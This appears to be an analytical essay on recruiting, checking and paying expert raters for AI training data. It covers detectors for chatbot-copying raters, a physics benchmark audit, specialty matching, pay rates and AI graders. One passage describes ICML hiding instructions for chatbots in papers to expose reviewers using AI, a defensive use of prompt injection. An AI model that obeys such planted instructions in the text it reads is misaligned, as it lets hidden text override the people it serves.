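Monitoring records can put workers at risk if they leak. At least seven class actions followed a data breach at Mercor, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The breach allegedly exposed recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers.

### Hidden questions and unusual agreement

Hidden pairs, in which the better answer is already known, catch raters who guess. But *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference work typically has no true label, because raters may legitimately prefer different answers. Even when there is a right answer, ordinary hidden pairs favor raters who use AI, because a chatbot does better on them than many experts.

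Developers could instead hide pairs that popular chatbots get wrong. Suppose an honest expert gets each of five such pairs right 77 percent of the time, and someone copying a chatbot does so 10 percent of the time. Removing everyone with fewer than two correct answers would remove 92 percent of the copiers and about 1 percent of the experts. But pairs that a strong chatbot gets wrong may be hard for experts too, and they stop exposing copiers once a new model gets them right.

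ICML's organizers used a different trap, hiding instructions for chatbots in the papers that reviewers read. Shah, who led the effort, told The Transmitter (2026) that the trap identified hundreds of reviewers using AI against the rules. Another researcher, Atito, calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the bigger problems of peer review unsolved. A vendor could hide similar text in the answers that raters compare, but this method would miss anyone who photographs the screen.

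Checking whether raters agree with one another may completely fail to catch those who copy a chatbot's answers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labeling tasks from 14 papers and found that language models agreed with human coders about as closely as the coders agreed among themselves. Crowdworkers agreed with the coders less. An agreement check would therefore be more likely to remove an honest amateur than someone copying a chatbot.

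*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that needs neither written text nor known answers. The developer has a chatbot label the pairs that raters labeled, then groups the pairs by the chatbot's choice. Within each group, the method measures how often two raters give the same label to the same pair, and subtracts how often their labels match on two different pairs. Someone who copies the chatbot gives the same label throughout the group, so the difference is about zero. Honest experts agree more often on the same pair than on different pairs because both respond to its content.

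Suppose that each expert is right with probability q, the chatbot is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated. The expected score for two honest experts is then

2a(1 − a)(2q − 1)²

As a chatbot gets more accurate, it becomes harder to tell an honest expert from someone who copies the chatbot. With q at 0.77, the score falls from 0.093 when the chatbot is right 80 percent of the time to 0.043 when it is right 92 percent of the time.

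Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, the dataset Jha used, after replacing some raters with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, while others guessed or mostly gave the most common label. Given one cheat and one original rater, the method ranked the original rater higher 85 percent of the time, compared with 65 to 70 percent for the alternatives. Real cheats may be harder to catch, particularly if they use AI only on difficult pairs.

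Even 85 percent would mean many false accusations. If the scores of cheats and honest raters follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that wrongly flags 5 percent of honest raters catches about 43 percent of cheats. In a project with 1,000 cheats among 10,000 raters, reviewers would catch about 430 cheats and accuse 450 honest raters.

### AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors can only examine written work, such as a rater's explanation or a rubric. Scale's supervisors were advised to use one, ZeroGPT, on the Bulba program, while OpenAI's project rules forbid detectors. Research supports OpenAI's rule. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, conclude from earlier studies that nobody can yet reliably separate human answers from AI-assisted ones in crowdsourced text. Detectors perform much worse on text that has been paraphrased or that differs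 from their training data.

Human readers also make mistakes. Xu and Malkin had two people judge which survey answers came from AI. Together, the two readers suspected six participants whom the copy-paste and self-report rule had not flagged, and cleared 11 whom the rule had flagged. Raters who know what reviewers look for could probably hide AI use better.

Workers falsely accused of submitting AI-written answers can lose money. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had seen answers they believed were AI-written. Of this group, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment, mostly based on clues such as writing style and speed. A vendor that sees such clues could reduce the harm by asking the rater to explain a judgment live before deciding whether to dismiss the rater.

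### When AI help might be acceptable

A total ban on AI may also deprive developers of some good labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people without AI tools matched earlier human labels on 81 percent of objective pairs and 76 percent of subjective ones. A process that combined a language model with human checking matched 87 and 77 percent, and adding retrieved examples raised this to 93 and 84 percent. But the earlier labels may themselves be wrong, and the retrieved examples may have made the new labels more like them.

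A better test would use pairs whose right answer is known independently, for instance from a laboratory result. It would randomly assign experts to work alone, to consult a chatbot freely, or to consult it only after recording their own choice. An expert who blindly copies a good chatbot can score higher on average than one who thinks independently, so researchers would need to look separately at the pairs the chatbot gets wrong. If experts with AI catch as many of these errors as experts alone, and do better on the other pairs, the case for banning chatbots is weak. If they catch fewer, researchers could train one reward model on each group's labels to see whether the gains on other pairs make up for the missed errors.

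## How closely must a rater's specialty match the question?

A doctorate in one field does not make its holder an expert in another, as the scores of GPQA's non-experts showed. The same problem can arise within a discipline. For example, many physicists who model galaxies last studied magnetism in crystals as undergraduates. Subfield matching gives each item to a rater who works in its specialty. This is harder to arrange than matching by discipline because fewer people qualify, so whether it is worth the effort depends on how much a specialist notices that someone in a neighboring subfield would miss.

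### The 2026 physics audit

In a Yale-led audit of six physics benchmarks, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026), faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed problems from their own subfields. The aim was to explain why models had scored poorly on several of the benchmarks when physicists reported good results using models in their own work. The reviewers classed each apparent failure as a model error (the model was wrong), a grader error (the automatic grader had rejected a correct answer) or a benchmark error (the question or reference answer was defective).

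For four of the benchmarks, reviewers looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt in a separate run. One of the four was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions written by specialists. Its reviewers were physics PhD students, who each chose an area of expertise. The software asked each student for 30 reviews and let them skip up to 15 questions outside that area. The last column of the table gives the model's average score over four attempts, before the audit and on the questions that remained after it.

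| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% → 92.1% |

Of the 250 failures, only 12 were the model's fault.

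The improvement on Humanity's Last Exam comes almost entirely from removing questions. A score of 47.3 percent on 202 questions is about 95.5 correct answers. If the model scored zero on the 86 questions that reviewers rejected, dropping them would leave 95.5 out of 116, or 82 percent, without any change in marking. The new score therefore depends on whether the reviewers were right that those 86 questions were flawed. They also did not check the questions the model had passed, and the model may have matched wrong reference answers on some of them.

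Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on 56 of those (28.6 percent). A third reviewer settled each dispute. If both reviewers used the three labels in the same proportions as the final labels, kappa was about 0.46, which is modest for people working in or near their own subfields. Both had seen the same AI-written preliminary review, which may have raised their agreement.

Most of the disputes, however, were about whether the question or the grader was to blame. Reviewers disagreed about whether the model had made a mistake in only 22 cases, or 11 percent, and 13 of those were on Humanity's Last Exam. Even if all 13 were returned to the test and counted as model failures, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 71 percent.

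For the other two benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues instead assigned one specialist to each problem. CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions on condensed matter theory (the physics of solids and liquids), and CritPt has 70 research-level challenges from many areas. The specialist outlined an approach before reading any reference solution, then repaired the problem if possible, for example by adding a missing assumption. This led to changes in 29 of the 50 CMT questions and the removal of one, and the model's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent.

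The official answers to CritPt were not public, so the specialists worked out their own. They could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5 percent on the 54 remaining challenges, compared with 32.3 percent in an outside company's test of all 70. Rewording the questions explains little of this difference, since the model had already scored 82.6 percent against the specialists' answers with the original wording. The result depends heavily on the new answers, each of which came from only one specialist, although the project team reviewed the submissions. Anthropic corrected CritPt separately, and its Fable 5.1 model scored 88.4 percent on that version, which makes the result more credible.

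Ansari and colleagues left 14 of the 70 CritPt challenges unaudited because they lacked people with the right expertise, even though they could draw on a university physics department and outside help.

### Which errors need a specialist?

The audit did not have reviewers from other subfields check the same problems, so it does not isolate the effect of matching a reviewer's specialty to the question. Its published examples suggest that how close the match must be depends on the kind of error.

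In one question from Humanity's Last Exam, the reference answer for a ratio of two quantities was −√2. Both quantities have the form 1 − cos θ, which is never negative, so anyone who remembers school trigonometry could have rejected the answer. On PHYBench, the automatic marker gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18. A line of algebra shows that the two are equal. Most grader errors were of this sort, and they made up 38 percent of the failures that reviewers examined.

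A CritPt challenge about the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical model of a magnet, asked for the lowest energy but did not give the energy formula. Physicists use two conventions for the spins in such formulas, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. A reviewer from particle physics could follow the whole calculation without noticing that the question had a second reading. A rater comparing two AI answers to this question could miss it too, and might mark down a correct answer for using the less familiar convention.

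Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, found a similar mixture in bioengineering. They asked 17 experts from different research groups to review a combined set of 40 multiple-choice questions, made up of the 20 that the fewest AI models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had. The experts wanted to change or remove 16 of the hard questions and five of the easy ones. They often blamed ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important", or a second defensible answer, and less often the depth of knowledge required. An outsider can spot vague wording, but it usually takes someone who knows the experiments to recognize that a second answer is defensible.

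### Specialists and neighboring experts in medicine

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of specialty matching. It reanalyzes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether AI answers met particular criteria in HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations for evaluating models. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases. Judging a case in one's own specialty made no detectable difference to disagreement (p = 0.40).

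This is weak evidence against matching. Borgohain and Mariathas describe their test as underpowered because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the other cases the physician had rated, and on average only about 42 percent of those cases fell in the inferred specialty. Disagreement is also a poor measure of accuracy. A cardiologist who catches a mistake will disagree with a family doctor who misses it but agree with another cardiologist who also catches it. Judging many of the criteria, such as whether an answer asks for missing information or sends an emergency to hospital, probably depends more on general medical training than on a specialty.

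Borgohain and Mariathas also found that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Genuine medical uncertainty had no such effect. A developer may therefore gain more from adding the patient's age and medication to the question than from looking for a rarer specialist.

Specialists may also apply stricter standards in their own area. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), a panel of mostly internal medicine physicians rated AI answers lower on internal medicine cases, and the study suggests that familiarity made them more demanding. But the answers may have been worse on those cases, since earlier work had also found AI diagnoses less accurate in internal medicine. If the strictness is real, a developer who compares a model's scores across specialties will partly be measuring differences in how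 strict the raters are. By contrast, the cancer researchers who forecast replications trusted studies in their own area more.

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, compared raters with different amounts of medical training. They split chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases into short sections. A group of medical professionals, students training for medical jobs and AI researchers checked the sections first. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections, and the first raters had disagreed with each other or with an AI grader on nearly all of these. In 70 percent of comparisons, the medical expert saw an error where the first rater had seen none. The reverse happened in under 3 percent.

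The two groups did different jobs, which may explain some of the enormous gap between them. The experts saw only suspicious sections and read comments explaining what might be wrong. They had also qualified through the Prolific platform's certification of medical expertise, so the study does not compare cystic fibrosis specialists with other doctors. When two experts judged the same section, they agreed 81 percent of the time, which is hardly more than chance because nearly every section got the same label. A separate group of fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence for their verdicts, reached the same conclusion as the medical experts on 73 percent of sections. Good sources may make up for some missing expertise, at least on questions that the literature has settled.

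Law may need closer matching than medicine. A tax lawyer and a family lawyer can hold the same licence, and the right advice may differ between states even within one specialty. A rater for a question on Texas divorce law would ideally be a family lawyer who practises in Texas. This argument is based on how legal practice is organized, and measuring how much matching affects accuracy would require comparing different lawyers' ratings of the same answers.

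### Google's rule against skipping

Until December 2024, contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models were instructed to skip prompts if they lacked "critical expertise", for instance in coding or mathematics. Google then told GlobalLogic, the outsourcing firm that managed them, to stop allowing such skips, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which draws on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. The new instructions told contractors to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they did not know the area. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if harmful content required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the item to someone better.

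Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were supposed to judge only the parts they understood.

This defense has some merit, since raters can judge style without knowing the subject. The rule could work if raters score facts and style separately and Google discards the factual scores that come with a note. If raters give one overall score, their opinion of the layout affects a score that appears to rate the whole answer, and combining scores from several raters does not remove a bias they share. Google's reply does not make clear which of these happens.

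Google does not appear to have said since then whether the rule still applies. The Guardian investigated the company's contracted raters in September 2025. Its report begins with a technical writer from Texas whom a recruiter had approached about a vaguely titled writing job. Casilli (2025) reprints this opening in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

### Ways to match raters and items

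The simplest way to match raters to questions is to ask them for their specialties, but people draw the boundaries between fields differently, and those who want more work have a reason to claim more fields. Each question also needs a specialty label. Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model assign HealthBench prompts to 26 medical specialties, and it put 41 percent in family medicine or internal medicine. Such labels are inexpensive, but broad ones may omit the distinction that matters. The label "physics" does not separate a question about the Kitaev model from one about galaxies, and even under "condensed matter," the Kitaev question might go to someone who studies polymers.

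Some projects do not match raters to questions even by broad discipline. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written literature reviews, reports that earlier tests of this kind used only computer scientists for their human checks. It recruited 30 experts with doctoral-level training across ten disciplines, an average of three per discipline. Disciplines differ in what a good review looks like. Physics reviews in the *SurveyLens* collection contain more than 400 equations each, while a sociology review is mostly narrative.

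A skip option corrects for bad tags because raters see each item before deciding whether to review it, but how well it works depends on incentives. Raters paid per completed item have a reason not to skip, while those paid hourly may skip whatever looks tedious. The physics audit allowed 15 skips for 30 reviews, so a reviewer could turn down up to a third of the questions shown. The developer also has to follow up on items that everyone skips, because these are likely to be the most specialized, and without them the data will make the model look better understood than it is.

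When an item goes to a whole panel, a rater can answer "not my expertise", and the developer counts this as no vote. Suppose two experts, each right 77 percent of the time, judge a pair of answers. If a coin flip settles any split, the result is also right 77 percent of the time. Adding a third expert of the same quality raises the accuracy of the majority to 87 percent. Adding an outsider who is right 56 percent of the time, like GPQA's non-experts under the know-or-guess model, raises it only to 79 percent, and adding an outsider who leans toward the more fluent wrong answer lowers it to 76 percent. The developer should record abstentions separately from ties, because a tie is a judgment that two answers are equally good, and a reward model trained on it will pull their scores together.

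When votes are optional, some questions get fewer than others. The 17 experts in Ye and colleagues' audit could have cast 680 votes on the 40 questions, but they cast 231. One question received 12 votes and another only two. A sensible rule is to set a minimum number of votes per question and send questions that fall short to new raters.

The last method estimates each rater's accuracy on each topic from the ratings themselves. The classic procedure, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, needs no answer key. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each rater departs from them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the raters who made fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Ghiasvand and colleagues extend their own method, which learns raters' reliability while training a model, so that each rater has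 a separate reliability β for each task. For an item with K possible labels, the probability that a rater gives label y is

β × P(y) + (1 − β)/K

where P(y) is the probability that the trained model assigns to y. Suppose there are two labels and the model gives one of them a probability of 0.9. A chemist with a β of 0.8 in organic chemistry will choose that label with probability 0.82. If the same chemist's β in astronomy is 0.1, the probability is 0.54, so the method learns little from the chemist's astronomy labels. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the version with separate reliabilities on three simulated raters and three datasets. A real project has far more raters and topics, and fewer labels for each combination.

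That shortage is the main obstacle. Even with known answers, 25 hidden pairs in one topic would leave a margin of error of about 16 points either way around a true accuracy of 77 percent. Covering 100 topics so loosely would take 2,500 hidden pairs per rater. A common remedy is to blend a rater's record in the topic with their overall record:

estimated accuracy = (correct answers in the topic + m × overall accuracy) / (answers in the topic + m)

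The constant m sets how much evidence it takes to move the estimate away from the overall figure. With m at 20, a rater who is right 80 percent of the time overall but on only two of five polymer questions gets an estimate of 72 percent. Five questions are too few to justify excluding this rater, but enough to prefer someone else.

Topic scores may also predict less than developers hope. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a long-standing finding in medical education that doctors' performance on one case is a poor predictor of their performance on the next. In one study of 6,342 medical students, about 80 percent of the variation in errors was at the level of individual items.

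### How a pool of 500 scientists thins out

Suppose a developer has 500 scientists spread at random over 100 subfields, and every item needs three raters from its own subfield. Each subfield has five scientists on average, but some have fewer by chance. The table shows what happens if only half of the scientists are available in a given week and four-fifths of those pass the project's screening.

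| Scientists who remain | Average per subfield | Subfields with fewer than three |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 5 | 12 |
| 250 available this week | 2.5 | 54 |
| 200 available and screened | 2 | 68 |

The developer can staff about a third of the subfields. To staff all but five, it would need about 630 scientists who are available and pass the screening, which would require a pool of nearly 1,600. Real specialties also vary in size. If half of the 500 scientists work in ten popular subfields, about 43 of the other 90 subfields have fewer than three people, even before excluding those who are busy or fail the screening.

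Merging the 100 subfields into 20 broader areas solves the staffing problem, since each area then has ten available scientists on average, but many items will go to a scientist from a neighboring subfield. As a hypothetical example, suppose these neighbors are right 70 percent of the time and true specialists 77 percent. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three specialists is right 87 percent of the time, and matching that takes seven neighbors. Using the extra raters may be acceptable where neighbors are plentiful.

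The developer could also reserve its specialists for disputed items, though these are hard to predict. When Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict physician disagreement from features such as length and wording, the best model ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one only 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Collecting two initial ratings for each item reveals disputes directly. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), one more physician's rating settled 92 percent of the 2,770 cases that earlier ratings had left open, though the resulting decisions were not necessarily correct.

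With the same illustrative figures, two neighbors disagree on 42 percent of items. If one specialist decides those items, overall accuracy is 81 percent, and the project uses 0.42 specialist ratings per item instead of three. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that AI graders generally picked the same best system as clinical specialists but ranked the others differently, so an AI grader may not be an adequate substitute for the specialist.

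This arrangement fails when raters from neighboring specialties make the same mistake. Two physicists who know only the common spin convention would agree on the wrong answer to the Kitaev question, so the question would never reach the specialist. Sending specialists a random sample of the undisputed items as well would show how often this happens.

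## What do expert judgments cost, and how many experts are there?

In recent studies, physicians earned between $125 and $200 an hour for judging medical cases and answers, and some recruiters advertise $400 an hour to lawyers. Whether these rates are expensive depends on how long each judgment takes and how many cheaper labels it replaces. In a narrow specialty, a developer may also run out of available experts before it has spent its budget.

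### What raters earn

Studies that disclose their payments are a better guide to cost than job advertisements, which show only what a recruiter offers. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid $35 an hour to 46 contractors who graded search results in subjects where they held at least a bachelor's degree. Cecil and Freedman paid $130 an hour to the 21 general practitioners on Prolific who reviewed their chatbot answers, and about $30 to the fact-checkers. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hired ten physicians through the medical labeling platform Centaur Labs to decide what care patients needed. The seven from the United States earned $200 an hour, 60 percent more than the $125 paid to the three from elsewhere for the same task, so location can greatly affect pay even among people with the same kind of degree.

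Advertised rates vary much more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* calculates the median rate on each platform's public job board. The table shows the highest and lowest of these medians for the four weeks to December 4, 2026.

| Field | Highest advertised median | Lowest advertised median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
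| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Part of the spread is geographic. For law, medicine and finance together, the best-paying platform advertises 25 times as much as the worst-paying one worldwide, but 12.5 times as much for jobs open to US residents. The categories are also broad enough to include both nurses and surgeons. Narrow specialties can pay more. The median advertised rate for mathematics and science jobs open to US residents is $90, while PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reported that recruiters offered $170 to experts in condensed matter physics. The same recruiters offered up to $120 to software engineers and $400 to civil rights attorneys. An advertisement doesn't show whether anyone was hired at that rate, or for how many hours.

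The work also doesn't always last. In November 2025, according to press reports, Mercor ended a project for Meta that had employed about 5,000 contractors and offered many of them similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21. These were generalists, but specialists depend on the same few clients, and a client can leave suddenly, as Meta did when it suspended its work with Mercor in 2026.

### From hourly pay to the price of a judgment

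The table converts these rates into the cost of three kinds of work. Ten minutes is enough to compare two short answers. An hour is closer to the time graders needed for the professional documents in OpenAI's GDPval. The last column uses the 10 to 20 hours that a ProfBench task took, from writing the question to marking the answers.

| Rater | Pay per hour | Ten-minute comparison | Hour-long comparison | Full rubric task |
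|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate in the subject | $35 | $5.83 | $35 | $350–$700 |
| Physician outside the US, Centaur | $125 | $20.83 | $125 | $1,250–$2,500 |
| General practitioner, Prolific | $130 | $21.67 | $130 | $1,300–$2,600 |
| US physician, Centaur | $200 | $33.33 | $200 | $2,000–$4,000 |
| Condensed matter physicist (advertised) | $170 | $28.33 | $170 | $1,700–$3,400 |
| Civil rights attorney (advertised) | $400 | $66.67 | $400 | $4,000–$8,000 |

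A developer pays more than this, because vendors and platforms add their own charges and one judgment per item is often not enough. Schmidt and colleagues had three people grade each set of documents. Single grades were not very reliable (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.571), but the average of the three grades had a reliability of 0.80. Gourabathina and colleagues also collected three physicians' decisions per case. Three general practitioners cost $65 for a ten-minute comparison, and three US physicians cost $600 for an hour-long one.

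The STEM part of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference training set has 4,918 comparisons. Paying three people $90 an hour to spend ten minutes each on every comparison would cost about $221,000. ProfBench's 80 tasks took between 800 and 1,600 hours, not counting the reviewers' time. ProfBench doesn't give an hourly rate but reports that it often exceeded what the same professionals earn in full-time jobs. At $130 an hour, the experts' time would have cost between $104,000 and $208,000.

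### When the expert is cheaper

Suppose non-experts earn $15 an hour and take as long over each label as experts do. If one expert label is worth about 27 independent non-expert labels, as inferred from the GPQA scores, then experts are cheaper at any rate below $405 an hour (27 × $15). Every rate in the table above is below that, though the attorney's is only just below it.

The break-even depends heavily on how accurate the non-experts are, and GPQA's questions were written to be hard for them. In the next table, the expert's label accuracy stays at 77 percent while the non-experts' accuracy rises.

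| Non-expert label accuracy | Non-expert labels worth one expert label | Break-even pay for the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 27 | $405 |
| 60% | 9.5 | $143 |
| 65% | 4.0 | $60 |
| 70% | 2.1 | $31 |

At 60 percent, a general practitioner at $130 is still slightly cheaper than a crowd, but a US physician at $200 is not. At 70 percent, even the graduate at $35 costs more than a crowd. Experts would also do better on easier questions, which would push the break-even back up, but a developer who sends every question to a specialist will still overpay for many of them.

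The time each person needs matters as much as pay. GPQA's non-experts spent more than half an hour on a question. If an expert needs only ten minutes, each non-expert label takes more than three times as long, and the break-even expert rate rises above $1,200 an hour. The rate falls to about $67 if non-experts can reliably abstain when they don't know, because fewer than five of their attempts can then replace one by an expert. That is less than any physician in the table earns, so a well-designed "I don't know" option could save more money than bargaining hard over pay. If non-experts tend to prefer the same wrong answer, however, there is no break-even rate.

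Expensive raters aren't always careful. In the first round of Cecil and Freedman's study, medical experts caught 12 percent of the errors that the later medical review supported, students in medical training 22 percent, and AI researchers 37 percent. The groups read different selections of text, so the ranking is uncertain. The students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical experts could rely on memory. If that explains the difference, a developer could get more from each hour by requiring raters to look things up than by hiring more senior people.

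### How many experts are there?

Vendors' registration figures are a poor guide to how many people are working. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a day, so between 30,000 people (if the same people work every day) and 210,000 (if nobody works more than one day) work for it in a week. That is 0.6 to 4.2 percent of its network of five million, across all the fields it covers.

A project can depend on very few people. The 21 practitioners in Cecil and Freedman's study reviewed between 6 and 135 passages each. The ten physicians at Centaur produced 7,356 annotations, or about 736 per person, so a blind spot in one of them would affect many labels.

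Official counts of qualified people give a rough upper limit on the number of experts in a specialty. American universities award about 2,000 physics doctorates a year, roughly a fifth of them in condensed matter. Graduating classes used to be smaller, so 35 years of condensed matter graduates come to perhaps 10,000 people, and half of them might still know the field well. The American Board of Pediatrics has certified fewer than 2,000 specialists in children's infectious diseases, and perhaps 1,500 still practice. The State Bar of Texas has more than 100,000 active members, but around 1,000 or fewer hold its board certification in family law.

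The table assumes that a tenth of these people would consider rating AI outputs, that a fifth of those are free in a given week, and that each then works ten hours. Both shares are guesses, and the results change in proportion to each.

| US specialty | Qualified and current | Willing | Active in a week | Ten-minute judgments per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter physics | 5,000 | 500 | 100 | 6,000 |
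| Children's infectious diseases | 1,500 | 150 | 30 | 1,800 |
| Texas family law, board-certified | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 1,200 |

With three judgments per item, the infectious disease specialists could label 600 items a week. A set the size of NVIDIA's STEM collection would occupy all of them for about eight weeks, leaving none for other developers. If they instead wrote rubrics, at 15 hours per task, they would finish 20 tasks a week. Hiring abroad would add many physicists but very few Texas family lawyers. Accepting uncertified lawyers who handle divorces every day would add many more people, which is a reason not to make the credential stricter than the question requires.

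Developers therefore have enough specialists for rubrics, disputed cases and checks, at least if they plan ahead, but probably not enough to label large training sets in every narrow field at once.

### Why qualified people turn the work down

The simplest reason experts turn down rating work is that they already have other work. Over a 2,000-hour year, $130 an hour comes to $260,000 and $200 an hour to $400,000, which is roughly what many American physicians already earn, with benefits and a predictable income. For them, the alternative to rating might be an extra Saturday clinic. For a postdoctoral researcher on $65,000 a year, or about $32 an hour, $90 an hour is a large raise, so active raters are probably more likely to be early in their careers. Many postdocs in the United States also hold visas that restrict outside work, so some of those with the most to gain financially can't legally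 rate.

Employers and clients also limit the supply of experts. A hospital or law firm may require permission for paid outside work, and a banker can't turn a recent deal into a test question. ProfBench's experts could use only documents available on the public internet. This protects clients but excludes some of the knowledge that makes practitioners worth hiring.

Short projects also put experts off. A physician who gives up a regular shift for a project that ends after two weeks may not do so again, even if the hourly rate was excellent. Some experts are also reluctant to train a replacement. If each gig is as short-lived as Dzieza expects, they have a practical reason to refuse, besides any moral one. Others may accept the money, reasoning that someone else will teach the model anyway.

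Layoffs, however, have enlarged the pool of experts. Technology companies have cut programming jobs, and cuts to US research funding since 2025 have left more scientists looking for income. Experts now make up 30 percent of participants on Prolific, according to PYMNTS, and data annotator ranks fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing jobs in the United States. The larger pool helps developers most in software and the general sciences, but does little for children's infectious diseases, where hospitals struggle to fill training posts. People who have left a field also lose touch with it, so someone who has been laid off remains a well-qualified rater for only a few years.

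### Sending only the hard items to experts

Developers can save experts' time by having cheaper raters or AI models review outputs first. Cecil and Freedman started with about 2,160 passages that contained a factual claim and sent 834 of them (39 percent) to the practitioners. In 402 of these, the first raters had disagreed with one another, and in 389, only an AI grader, GPT-5, had reported a problem. The practitioners found errors in 692 of the 834, so most of the passages selected for them did need attention.

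Let e be the cost of an expert judgment, f the cost of the first look, and s the share of items that go on to an expert. Routing saves money if

f < (1 − s) × e

If a practitioner paid $130 an hour needs five minutes per passage, the expert cost per passage, e, is $10.83. If the share of passages that still need an expert, s, is 0.39, the first look has to cost less than about $6.65 per passage. A student paid $18 an hour costs $1.50 for the same five minutes, so a developer could have up to four students check each passage and stay under that limit. The expert bill for the whole set would fall from about $23,000 to $9,000.

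The filter in this study relied heavily on the AI grader, GPT-5, which caught 71 percent of the errors in the final medical reference, while the average first rater caught 21 percent. That comparison is biased in GPT-5's favor because its reports helped determine which passages the practitioners saw. In new runs that weren't used to select passages, GPT-5 caught 67 percent of the errors and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 59 percent, still far more than the human raters.

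An expert who reviews only flagged passages never sees the errors that everyone else missed. Cecil and Freedman had asked a model to plant an error in 140 of the answers, and they used this knowledge to add 35 passages in which neither the raters nor GPT-5 had noticed anything. A developer working with ordinary outputs has no list of planted errors to draw on. The practitioners saw an error in 65 percent of cases on first reading and in a further 20 percent after reading the comments from the first raters and GPT-5. Some practitioners may have recognized real mistakes because of the comments, and some may have accepted mistakes that weren't there.

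AI graders that discuss their answers are a poor filter for deciding which items to send to experts, because they end up agreeing even when they are wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three models compared labels and reasons on tasks from finance, law and biomedicine, and nearly all disagreements disappeared within two rounds. Accuracy rose too, but discussion rarely corrects an item that all three models got wrong at the start. A developer who uses disagreement to choose items for expert review should therefore use the models' first answers. The best model in the study matched the experts' labels on 84.5 percent of passages from biomedical abstracts but only 46.5 percent of excerpts from legal decisions. The models were from early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better.

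### What AI graders cost and how well they match experts

If experts write the rubric, an AI grader can apply it at almost no cost. Wang and colleagues tested more than 40 models in this role on the public half of ProfBench, roughly 3,500 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. They measured agreement with the experts by Macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the "yes" and "no" decisions so that the more common label doesn't dominate. They also worried that graders would favor some models' answers. For each of the three models that had written the answers, they calculated

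bias = average of (grader's decision − expert's decision)

with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. They then subtracted the gap between the highest and lowest bias from the Macro-F1 score.

| Grader | Macro-F1 | Gap in bias | Score after subtraction | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.2 | 1.0 | 78.2 | $41.46 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mixed effort | 78.7 | 0.5 | 78.2 | $0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 0.9 | 75.4 | $11.31 |
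| GPT-4.1-nano | 67.9 | 13.8 | 54.1 | $0.56 |

They chose GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and let it reason at length only about physics, chemistry and style. A run costs 70 cents, or about 0.02 cents per decision. If a specialist paid $130 an hour needed two minutes per decision, the same work would cost about $15,000. The smallest model in the table is slightly cheaper but would distort the results, because it marked OpenAI's o3 down by 14.5 points and Grok 4 by only 0.7.

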